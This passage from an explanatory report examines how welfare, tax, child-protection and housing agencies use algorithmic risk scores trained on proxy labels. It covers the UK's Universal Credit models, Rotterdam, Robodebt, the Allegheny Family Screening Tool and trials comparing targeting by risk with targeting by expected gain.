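Reform then became harder. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2021 executive order on racial equity that had pushed federal agencies to look for such disparities. In the first half of that year, the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce, including many of the experienced auditors it would need to audit business returns. As of 2026, it is unclear whether the racial gap has narrowed. The estimates by Elzayn and colleagues end with the 2018 tax year, before any of these changes.

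### Britain's Universal Credit models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and in the year to March 2025 the department paid 1.4 million of these, worth £0.8 billion. An algorithm scores the requests, and a caseworker reviews those with high scores before deciding whether to pay. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which reports findings by the UK's public spending watchdog, dates the model to 2021–22.

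DWP describes the score as the probability that a request is fraudulent. Its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data", and DWP withholds the description of the training data.

In DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), the main text refers to requests that a caseworker confirmed to be fraudulent, but the statistical annex counts a referral as correct whenever the caseworker refused to pay. A refusal is weaker evidence than a finding of fraud, because a caseworker might also refuse someone who misunderstood a question or couldn't produce a document. The official estimate of losses on advances, between nothing and £60 million a year, also combines fraud with error.

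The department released its February 2024 fairness analysis, the first to become public, to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what caseworkers then decided. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, a committee of MPs concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department promised to publish its analyses of bias.

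For each group, the 2025 assessment compares the share of requests that the model flagged with the share of flagged requests that caseworkers refused. DWP considers the result good if the two shares move in the same direction.

| Group | Flagged by the model | Refused once flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 34, compared with 35 to 44 | More often | More often |
| Other age groups, compared with 35 to 44 | More often | Less often |
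| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | More often | About equally often |

The figures also moved in the same direction for couples and for people who had reported an illness. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model, but decided to retrain it because of the results for nationality and the other age groups.

Its standard is odd. If caseworkers refuse flagged requests equally often in two groups, the model probably requires similarly strong evidence to flag people in both, at least judging by refusals. The result for non-UK nationals is therefore less troubling than the department suggests. A higher refusal rate, which the department treats as reassuring, can mean that the model flags people in that group only when the evidence is unusually strong. The second row is the clearest warning, because the model flagged people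 more often on weaker grounds. These are rough guides, because averages can hide differences among the cases closest to the cut-off.

Neither figure separates fraud from error. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 requests are fraudulent among both healthy and ill claimants, but caseworkers also refuse 20 honest healthy people and 80 honest ill people per 1,000 because of paperwork problems. A model trained on refusals would treat illness as a risk factor. It could easily flag ill people more often and have more of its flags confirmed, and the department would consider that a good result even though both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

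The assessment also has large gaps. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it covered, because too few of the flagged claimants had filled in the equality questionnaire. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people concerned have answered, so it couldn't test for differences by race. In August 2026, the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of European citizens living in the UK, said the department had assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. The department had nevertheless measured a difference by nationality a year earlier.

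Unlike many agencies that use such systems, the department mixes randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which. This allows a fair comparison, in which the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding requests that caseworkers refuse. The random cases could also supply training labels that don't depend on whom the model flagged in the past.

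The department has begun testing machine learning on a much larger set of checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are for the right amount. MPs heard in November 2026 about a limited live test of a model that helps choose the claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers have warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged.

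The label matters even more here. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a guide by an advice charity, explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. A model trained on claims found incorrect would treat a mother who forgot to report a change in her childcare costs the same as someone who invented a tenancy. That would suit a service that corrected both overpayments and underpayments, but the department presents these reviews as part of its campaign against fraud and error.

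Outsiders still can't see how such models affect different groups. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of the suspicions proved right, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents and reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department's analyses of several pilot models also found disparities.

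### Rotterdam: learning from past investigations

Rotterdam used an algorithm between 2017 and 2021 to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. The model's developers had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, labeled by whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, so someone who had made a mistake on a form could get the same label as someone who had hidden a job.

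These are selective labels, because the city had them only for people it had investigated. They also depend on how hard the investigators looked, much as a diagnosis depends on access to a doctor. Suppose 20% of investigated parents and 20% of investigated childless people have broken a rule. Investigators visit the parents at home and go through their bank statements, which reveals 90% of the breaches. They only send the childless people a letter, which reveals 50%. The training data will show a breach rate of 18% for parents and 10% for childless people, and the model will rate parents as nearly twice as risky.

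The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions. The journalists found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. Some of these traits may be associated with more mistakes, especially poor Dutch, since the system is full of complicated forms. But people who can't follow a form need language help more than an investigation, and the label didn't distinguish them from people who should be investigated. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after its own audit office had criticised it. Amsterdam later built its own model and tested it in a pilot.

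### Robodebt: an average standing in for a fortnight

A proxy can do great damage without any machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing what people had told the welfare agency with the annual incomes in tax records. Entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, which the tax records didn't show. If a person failed to explain a discrepancy or could no longer find old payslips, the system divided the annual figure evenly:

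assumed income per fortnight = income for the year / 26

A hypothetical fruit picker earns $2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights and claims no benefit. She then has no work for 16 fortnights and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The rates are simplified.) She correctly reports that she has no income and receives 16 × $500 = $8,000.

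Her income for the year is $26,000, so the formula assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight, or $800 over the 16 fortnights. The government claims she owes $7,200, although she owes nothing. The proxy was accurate for people with steady pay, such as an office worker who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but badly wrong for seasonal and casual workers, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

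The Australian government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people by calculating debts from average income. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was not valid, and it later agreed to repay or cancel the others.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the families of people who took their own lives after receiving debt notices. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but that the proposal put to Cabinet omitted the warning. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions in public services and a body with the power to audit them.

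### The case for easy metrics

Agencies have reasons to prefer simple checks. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the average EITC audit takes five hours, while audits of the very rich take far longer and need a live caseworker. It also puts the share of EITC payments that were improper at 32% in 2022, up from 24% two years earlier, so an audit of a claimant has a good chance of finding an error.

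However, low cost per audit is a poor measure of value. In the simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, selecting audits by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit errors cost an extra $121 million a year in examiners' time and found an extra $1.8 billion. Assuming the much longer hours of the research audits raised the extra cost to only $295 million. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half.

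Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, find that face-to-face audits generally make taxpayers report more honestly in later years, while audits by mail sometimes have the opposite effect. But an agency can't train thousands of skilled auditors in a year, so if it switched targets quickly, it would probably have to audit fewer people.

Agencies also want to avoid checks that find nothing, which waste officials' time and put honest people under stress. Avoiding such checks is the best argument for the British model. Before the department used the model and other automated controls, every claimant had to attend an appointment before receiving an advance. Now most don't, and DWP reports that flagged requests approved by a caseworker typically take only one day longer. The direct savings are small, though. The department's most senior official told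 MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

An agency can avoid audits that find nothing without targeting small errors. In the IRS simulations, 89% of the returns chosen for predicted credit errors contained some underreporting, compared with 90% of those chosen for predicted total underreporting.

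The strongest defence of a label that mixes error with fraud is that the money may be legally recoverable in either case. British law allows the government to recover any overpaid Universal Credit, even if its own staff made the mistake, and Dutch law at the time required cities to reclaim money paid out because someone had failed to report a change, deliberately or not. An agency that wants to find recoverable money can therefore reasonably predict incorrect claims, but it has much less reason to call the result a fraud score or to send an investigator.

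The law explains less in the United States. Federal rules require the IRS to measure improper payments, which means auditing some EITC returns at random. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit errors over other underreporting. In Australia, the duty to recover overpayments could not justify Robodebt, because an average income did not prove that anyone had been overpaid.

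## Child protection and housing scores: records, a randomised trial and caseworkers' discussions

A child protection investigation burdens parents much as a fraud investigation burdens a benefit claimant. Unlike a fraud investigation, which does nothing for the claimant, it may also get help to a child in danger. A child protection agency can therefore be unfair by investigating some families too readily or by overlooking some children who need protection.

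American agencies receive about four million reports of suspected maltreatment a year and can't visit every family. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first automated predictive model to help staff choose which families to visit. The county had begun looking for such a tool in 2014 and selected a team from Auckland University of Technology, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

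### From the call to the decision

When someone in Pennsylvania reports a concern about a child, state staff first classify the report. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse as the law defines it. Most reports allege neglect, and for these the county can investigate ("screen in") or take no further action ("screen out").

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how call screeners use the tool. A screener reviews the allegation and the family's history in the county's records, then runs the tool. For each child in the home, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. It bases this estimate on past reports, court and jail records, other county data and birth records, but not race, and converts it into a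 score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

If the score is above 17 and a child in the household is 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor explicitly approves screening out the case. Since October 2019, staff have received a recommendation to screen out cases when the score is 12 or less and no child in the household is aged six or under. They can reject this recommendation without special approval. Investigators never see the score.

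The American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats design choices like these as policy decisions. One example is showing the highest score in the household, which gives a family with five children more chances of reaching a score of 18 than a family with one.

### What removals and repeat reports record

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates the probability of "safety issues so significant" that a judge will order a child's removal. That description combines the ideal target, serious danger, with the actual target, a judge's order.

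As with undiagnosed diabetes, the records include only the cases that somebody acted on. Suppose equal shares of the reported children in two groups are in danger. Investigators and judges remove 60% of the endangered children in the first group but 30% in the second, because more of the second group's parents can afford a lawyer or have a relative with a spare room. Even if judges never remove a safe child, a model trained on removals will rate the first group twice as risky.

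Rittenhouse and colleagues cite some evidence of such a gap by race. In Michigan, Baron and others found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. But they measured maltreatment by later investigations, which are also agency decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite evidence that Black children face a higher risk of maltreatment on average, largely because of poverty. Some of the racial difference in removals may therefore reflect real danger, and the agency's records can't show how much.

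Until November 2018, the tool used two models. One predicted removal if the county investigated, the other predicted a new report within two years if it did not, and screeners saw the higher of the two scores. Later versions predict only removal. Whether a family is reported again depends heavily on who sees it. Teachers, doctors and police officers are legally required to report their suspicions, so a family that sees them often is more likely to be reported. Several older studies also found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black.

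The inputs have a similar problem. The first version used records of public benefits and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. A mother who is treated for addiction through a public programme leaves a record that the tool can use, but a mother who pays a private clinic does not. If public treatment makes removal more likely partly because officials already know the family, the treatment record is the kind of extra feature that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn about. The second version dropped the public benefits records.

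### Hospital injuries as an outside check

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2020) compared risk scores with hospital injuries, an outcome that child protection staff do not decide. The study linked the scores of children reported in Allegheny County to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital, and compared children in the top 5% of predicted risk of removal with those in the bottom half. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that the high-risk group had 2.0 abuse-related injuries per 1,000 children, and the low-risk group 0.2. The scores were not linked to cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. A link would have suggested that the scores might simply be identifying children who were ill or in hospital more often.

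This is good evidence that the tool predicts more than the agency's own habits, but it does not show that children in equal danger get equal scores. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the developers' research group, says the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children and suggests the system may be under-protecting White children. If a high score is a stronger sign of injury for a White child than for a Black child, the tool may not be calibrated across the two groups for injuries, even if it is for removals.

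Hospital records also miss some kinds of harm. A toddler left alone all day may never have an injury that needs treatment, yet most of the reports the tool helps to screen are about neglect.

### What call screeners did with the scores

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more with the decisions that staff made with the tool's help from August 2016 to May 2018. The county then told them that some of their data contained errors and sent a new set. The table shows results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which repeats the work on the corrected records. These include 17,292 reports of Black children and 15,596 of White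 children after the launch, and a child reported more than once is counted each time.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff therefore produced a gap less than half as wide as the score alone would have. The rule based on the score would also have investigated more of these children, about 59% compared with the 47% that staff investigated. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in the original data staff produced a smaller gap than the score at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

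The first two rows are almost the same, so the table gives little sign that the tool changed the gap in practice. The gap also measures only statistical parity. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in investigation rates may be justified if a larger share of the reported Black children were in danger.

The corrected data reversed one finding. In the first analysis, the score alone was right more often than the staff (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the second it was right slightly less often (48.4% against 50.4%). A decision counted as right if it was to investigate a child who was later removed or soon reported again, or to screen out a child who was neither. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also compare judging staff by the tool's targets to scoring players "at a game they are not actually playing", because the nine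 call screeners and four supervisors they interviewed said they were not trying to predict those outcomes. The staff looked at the whole report and made allowances for what the tool couldn't know.

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some screeners saw incorrect scores, though most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. A follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that at a given displayed score, screeners were more likely to choose an investigation if the correct score was higher. It also found that senior screeners chose investigation more often than junior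 ones for similar reports with the same score.

Staff could evidently see some of what the faulty score had missed. But in these studies, a score is "wrong" only if it differs from what the model was meant to output. A score that predicted a child's removal from home perfectly but danger to the child badly would count as correct. The fault therefore can't show whether staff correct for a poorly chosen target, which the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit hardly did.

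### Before and after the launch

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied the gap over a longer period, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that the county was free to screen out. Before the launch, the county's investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children than for those involving only White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

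The two analyses of Allegheny's records give fairly similar gaps after the launch (7.6 points here and 7.1 in the table). Their estimates of the gap before the launch differ, partly because Stapleton and colleagues start their earlier period only in 2015 and count children instead of reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no steady trend before the launch, but in their yearly estimates the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, while the reduction among high-scoring families lasted.

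The high-risk protocol probably explains this. Before the launch, screeners were about nine percentage points more likely to choose an investigation for a high-scoring Black family than for a high-scoring White family. The protocol made investigation the default for both, and the difference fell by six points. A score that would widen the racial gap if it alone determined every decision can therefore narrow the gap in screeners' decisions, by leading them to treat families with equal scores more alike.

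The racial gap in removals within three months of a report also fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly half, although this estimate is less certain. The county seemed to miss fewer serious cases. The share of reports that it screened out but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county. A more important limitation is that they measure danger mainly by removals and confirmed allegations, which are again decisions by officials.

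### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided that problem by using hospital records as their outcome. Their trial included 4,681 children in a large, mostly White county in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022. The county used a similar tool from the same developers, which also predicted removal within two years. A computer randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores staff could see or a group whose scores they could not, and families kept their assignment if reported again.

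Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They heard the new allegation read aloud, looked up the scores if they were available, and talked until they agreed. The model used only the family's past, not the new allegation. No high-risk protocol required teams to investigate a family because of its score. Meeting notes show that teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

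Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit into a harm index:

- urgent admissions
- injuries
- avoidable emergency visits
- visits related to drugs or alcohol
- visits that doctors recorded as maltreatment
- injuries from assault or self-harm

The index put each count on a common scale and gave it equal weight, so the frequent kinds did not outweigh the rare ones. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the tool was available (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child (p = 0.068).

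The result is promising, though close to the threshold of statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index. The largest effect was in the most harmed 1% of children, a group that was 60% smaller when the tool was available, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison either.

Staff didn't achieve this by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, and seeing the scores didn't make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. But when staff had the tool, the children they chose not to investigate went on to suffer less harm, which suggests that staff got better at recognising who was safe. The share of visited children found to have injuries also rose by five percentage points from 6%. In the notes, teams with the tool mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in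 the family somewhat more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history left staff more time to think about its current circumstances, and that staff may have considered which children an investigation would help as well as which were at risk.

The findings on race are much weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

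Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how their software combined the estimates.

They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would probably have prevented no more harm than staff did with the tool's help, and it would have directed more investigations at Hispanic and low-income families. The estimate depends on how much good an investigation does, which the trial did not measure.

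The trial also tests whether repeat reports are a good target. Hospital injuries fell by a fifth, but repeat reports fell by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Police reports, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5%, while school reports rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but we would expect this pattern if repeat reports partly measure how often a family meets people who make reports.

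### Inside the meetings

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where workers discussed 207 reports. The meetings were recorded soon after the county introduced its own version of the tool. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score.

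Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded the rest. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant, and another found scores in the middle "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later went into care, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. In the transcripts, staff discussed the scores but not these percentages. They had to decide whether or not to investigate, and a score in the middle didn't seem to support either choice. They could have agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate.

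Caseworkers noted when the score matched their view and moved on, but when it didn't, they usually found reasons to discount it. They said that the tool gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it could not take account of a recent divorce. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did not use the new report. Others were based on misunderstandings, and caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, though this version did not include criminal records.

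The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts it had been inclined to dismiss. In the other, a score of 20 made a team uneasy about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse, so it alerted colleagues already dealing with the child. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision (p = 0.72).

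### Why the studies disagree

The transcripts suggest that the tool changed very little, while the trial found fewer injuries. The findings partly agree, because higher scores did not lead to more investigations in the trial either. If the tool works by changing what people discuss, counting the decisions that a score reversed will miss most of its effect. A study of 207 reports is also far too small to detect a change in hospital admissions.

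The timing of the score may also matter. Teams in Douglas County were told to look at it only after they had discussed the report and formed an initial view, whereas teams in the trial saw it before they deliberated, when it could still affect which questions they asked. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the two orders against each other.

In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed mainly among families with high scores, to whom the high-risk protocol applies. In the Colorado trial, which had no such protocol, it narrowed among Black children with low scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, found no significant effect on racial or economic disparities after Allegheny launched its score. An agency that adopted the score without the protocol could not assume it would get Allegheny's results, and the Colorado sample is too small to show what would happen instead.

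### Scores for people who need housing

A high score on the screening tool can lead to an unwelcome visit, but in other Allegheny County programs a high score brings an offer of help. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes Hello Baby, which uses a risk model to decide which families should get priority for support intended to prevent maltreatment. Another model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, ranks homeless people by their predicted jail stays and hospital use to help decide who should get scarce places in supported housing.

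These targets favour people who already use public services. Some homeless people avoid hospitals, perhaps because staff have treated them badly or they fear losing their belongings. Even a perfect forecast of hospital use would rank them below equally ill people who do go, because it would not count illness, or even death, without a hospital visit.

Newcomers to the county could also score low because their earlier hospital visits are in another county's files. The same could happen to a woman who sleeps in her car and keeps away from shelters and the police to avoid attention.

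Jail stays can distort the ranking in the other direction. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a forecast of jail stays will overstate their risk relative to others and move them up the queue for housing. If Black people also get less hospital care when they are equally ill, the hospital part of the target will move them down. The net effect could improve or worsen equity, and comparing average scores by race would not separate the two effects.

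The targets are easier to defend if the county's aim is to prevent jail stays and hospital visits, which are costly for the public and usually bad for the person. They are less useful for identifying who is most likely to come to harm on the street, and neither measure shows whose life a home would improve most. Asking people about their health and safety would reach some who avoid services, but many may be unwilling to tell a stranger about addiction or violence.

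### Replies to critics, and where the tools stand

Critics of the screening tool say it learns from biased decisions and could one day replace staff. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that Cheng and colleagues' comparison with the score alone is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. They argue that the relevant comparison is with the decisions staff made before they had the tool. That is the right comparison for a county deciding whether to keep it. But the high-risk protocol automates part of the decision. In Cheng and colleagues' original data, supervisors overrode the protocol for only about a fifth of the children it flagged, so how the score performs on its own still matters.

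The link with hospital injuries is the developers' best answer to the charge that the tool merely predicts official behaviour. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has also responded with a review of the research, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, which contrasts the perceived effects of such tools with their measured effects. Neither answer helps a parent challenge a particular decision, and families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to Associated Press reporting published by the Pulitzer Center.

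Allegheny County has kept the tool and updated it several times. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 ACLU survey in which 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Oregon, however, stopped using its algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California's social services department abandoned plans for a statewide tool partly for similar reasons. Illinois and Los Angeles County had earlier dropped private companies' products because of high error rates and secrecy, although Los Angeles later turned to Allegheny's developers for a new model. Grimon and Mills report that more agencies have adopted tools like the one in their trial since it ended.

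In England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care built models with four local councils and reported in 2020 that none had reached the accuracy the centre had set in advance. Those models also predicted officials' decisions, such as whether a child's case would escalate to a formal protection plan. The London borough of Hackney had dropped its own system in 2019. The number of English councils using such models in 2026 is hard to establish because the national requirement to publish details of algorithms applies to central government, not councils.

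## Field experiments: choosing people by risk or by how much they would gain

Even if Allegheny County knew exactly how ill every homeless person was, it would still have to choose between giving supported housing to the sickest people and giving it to those whose health a home would improve most. These may be different people, so a programme can measure need perfectly and still do less good than it could.

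*Risk* is the chance of a bad outcome without help. *Gain*, also called benefit or the treatment effect, is how much help would improve the outcome. In this invented example, a nurse has time to visit two of four patients.

| Patient | Risk of a hospital stay without visits | Risk with visits | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Chloe | 40% | 15% | 25 |
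| Dev | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The nurse prevents 0.22 hospital stays on average if she visits the two patients at highest risk, Ana and Ben, and 0.45 if she visits the two who would gain most, Chloe and Ben. Ana, who may be too ill for visits to help much, would gain the least, less even than Dev, whose risk is an eighth of hers.

People who use risk scores to allocate help usually assume that the two rankings agree, as the health systems in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit did. The assumption is hard to check. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with help, Y(0) the outcome without it, and X what the files record about that person. The gain for people with characteristics x is

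gain(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Each person either gets the help or doesn't, so no file shows that person's outcome both with and without it. Risk depends only on Y(0), the outcome without help, which an organisation can estimate from records that predate the programme. Researchers usually need a randomised trial to estimate gain, because they have to compare similar people with and without the help.

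### What trials show about the two rankings

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two trials at community colleges of the City University of New York, with more than 53,000 students who had not renewed by February. Some of them, chosen at random, received extra texts and emails about filing by the end of June. The messages raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

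Athey and her co-authors then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had sent the messages to only half the students.

| Which half gets the messages | Share of the full effect achieved |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file without them | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Highest estimated gain, flexible machine-learning method | 68% |
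| Highest estimated gain, simple formula | 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need a reminder most would have been worse than choosing at random. The simple formula assumes that messages multiply every student's odds of filing (the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing) by the same number. If it were 1.35, a 5% chance would rise to 6.6%, a 50% chance to 57.4% and a 95% chance to 96.2%, so students in the middle would gain most. A text message may be enough for someone who has been putting off a form, but it does little for someone who has left college. Students who had dropped out by the spring did respond less.

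However, the measured gain is also a proxy. The June deadline was not binding, so a student who filed in June instead of July counts as a full success, the same as one who would otherwise never have filed. If the unlikely filers who respond are more often students who would never have filed, the trial understates what the messages did for them. An organisation that switches from risk to gain still has to choose which outcome to measure the gain in.

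The choice is harder when the help is money for poor families. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, or three quarters of an average household's annual spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), Haushofer, Niehaus (a co-founder of GiveDirectly) and colleagues studied 4,749 eligible households there. They used 16 facts of the kind aid programmes usually collect, such as household size and major assets, to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much it would gain from it.

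The researchers compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. Without the transfer, the poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half predicted to gain most. The difference in gains was smaller for assets and income. Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger households tended to be better off per person and to gain more, perhaps because one member could start a business while the others kept up the regular work.

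The result also depended on which outcome was measured. On an index of food security, which covers things like skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half predicted to gain most, so there was no reason to pass over the poorest. On total household food consumption, the half predicted to gain most gained about twice as much as the poorest half. Haushofer and colleagues prefer this second measure because every household received the same sum, and a large family has to spread it over more people. A charity that cares mainly about whether anyone goes hungry could reasonably prefer the food security index.

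Doctors face the same choice with blood pressure drugs. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, combined two trials that had randomly assigned 10,672 participants to a systolic pressure target of below 120 or below 140 mmHg. Using the lower target for everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more reduced the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years by an estimated 1.65 percentage points. Using it for everyone predicted to benefit from it reduced the risk by an estimated 9.36 points.

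The second figure is hard to believe. Across all participants, the lower target reduced the risk from 9.3% to 7.7%, or 1.6 points. The method predicted a gain for about four fifths of them. If those patients really gained 9.4 points on average, the lower target must have caused roughly 30 extra events per 100 patients in the remaining fifth to bring the overall reduction down to 1.6 points. More likely, the method exaggerated the differences between patients. In the study's calibration check, real differences in gain were only about half as large as predicted. Inoue and colleagues say their approach needs validation.

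The result for the conventional rule is more convincing. Patients with a blood pressure of 130 or more gained 1.65 points, hardly more than the overall average, so among these trial participants a high reading predicted poorly who would benefit from the lower target.

The regressional Goodhart effect applies to predicted gains too, so choosing people by predicted gain often means choosing people whose gains are overestimated. In the Kenyan data, the households chosen using ordinary regression had predicted gains more than double their real ones, and they gained 20% less than households chosen using a method designed to estimate gains. Athey and her co-authors also found that their flexible method overstated the differences between students, which may be why the simple formula did better.

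All three studies tested the rankings on data from trials that had already finished. None used predicted gain to decide who got help and then measured the outcome. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that came closer. It gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the greatest estimated gain for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

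### Accurate warnings without clear results

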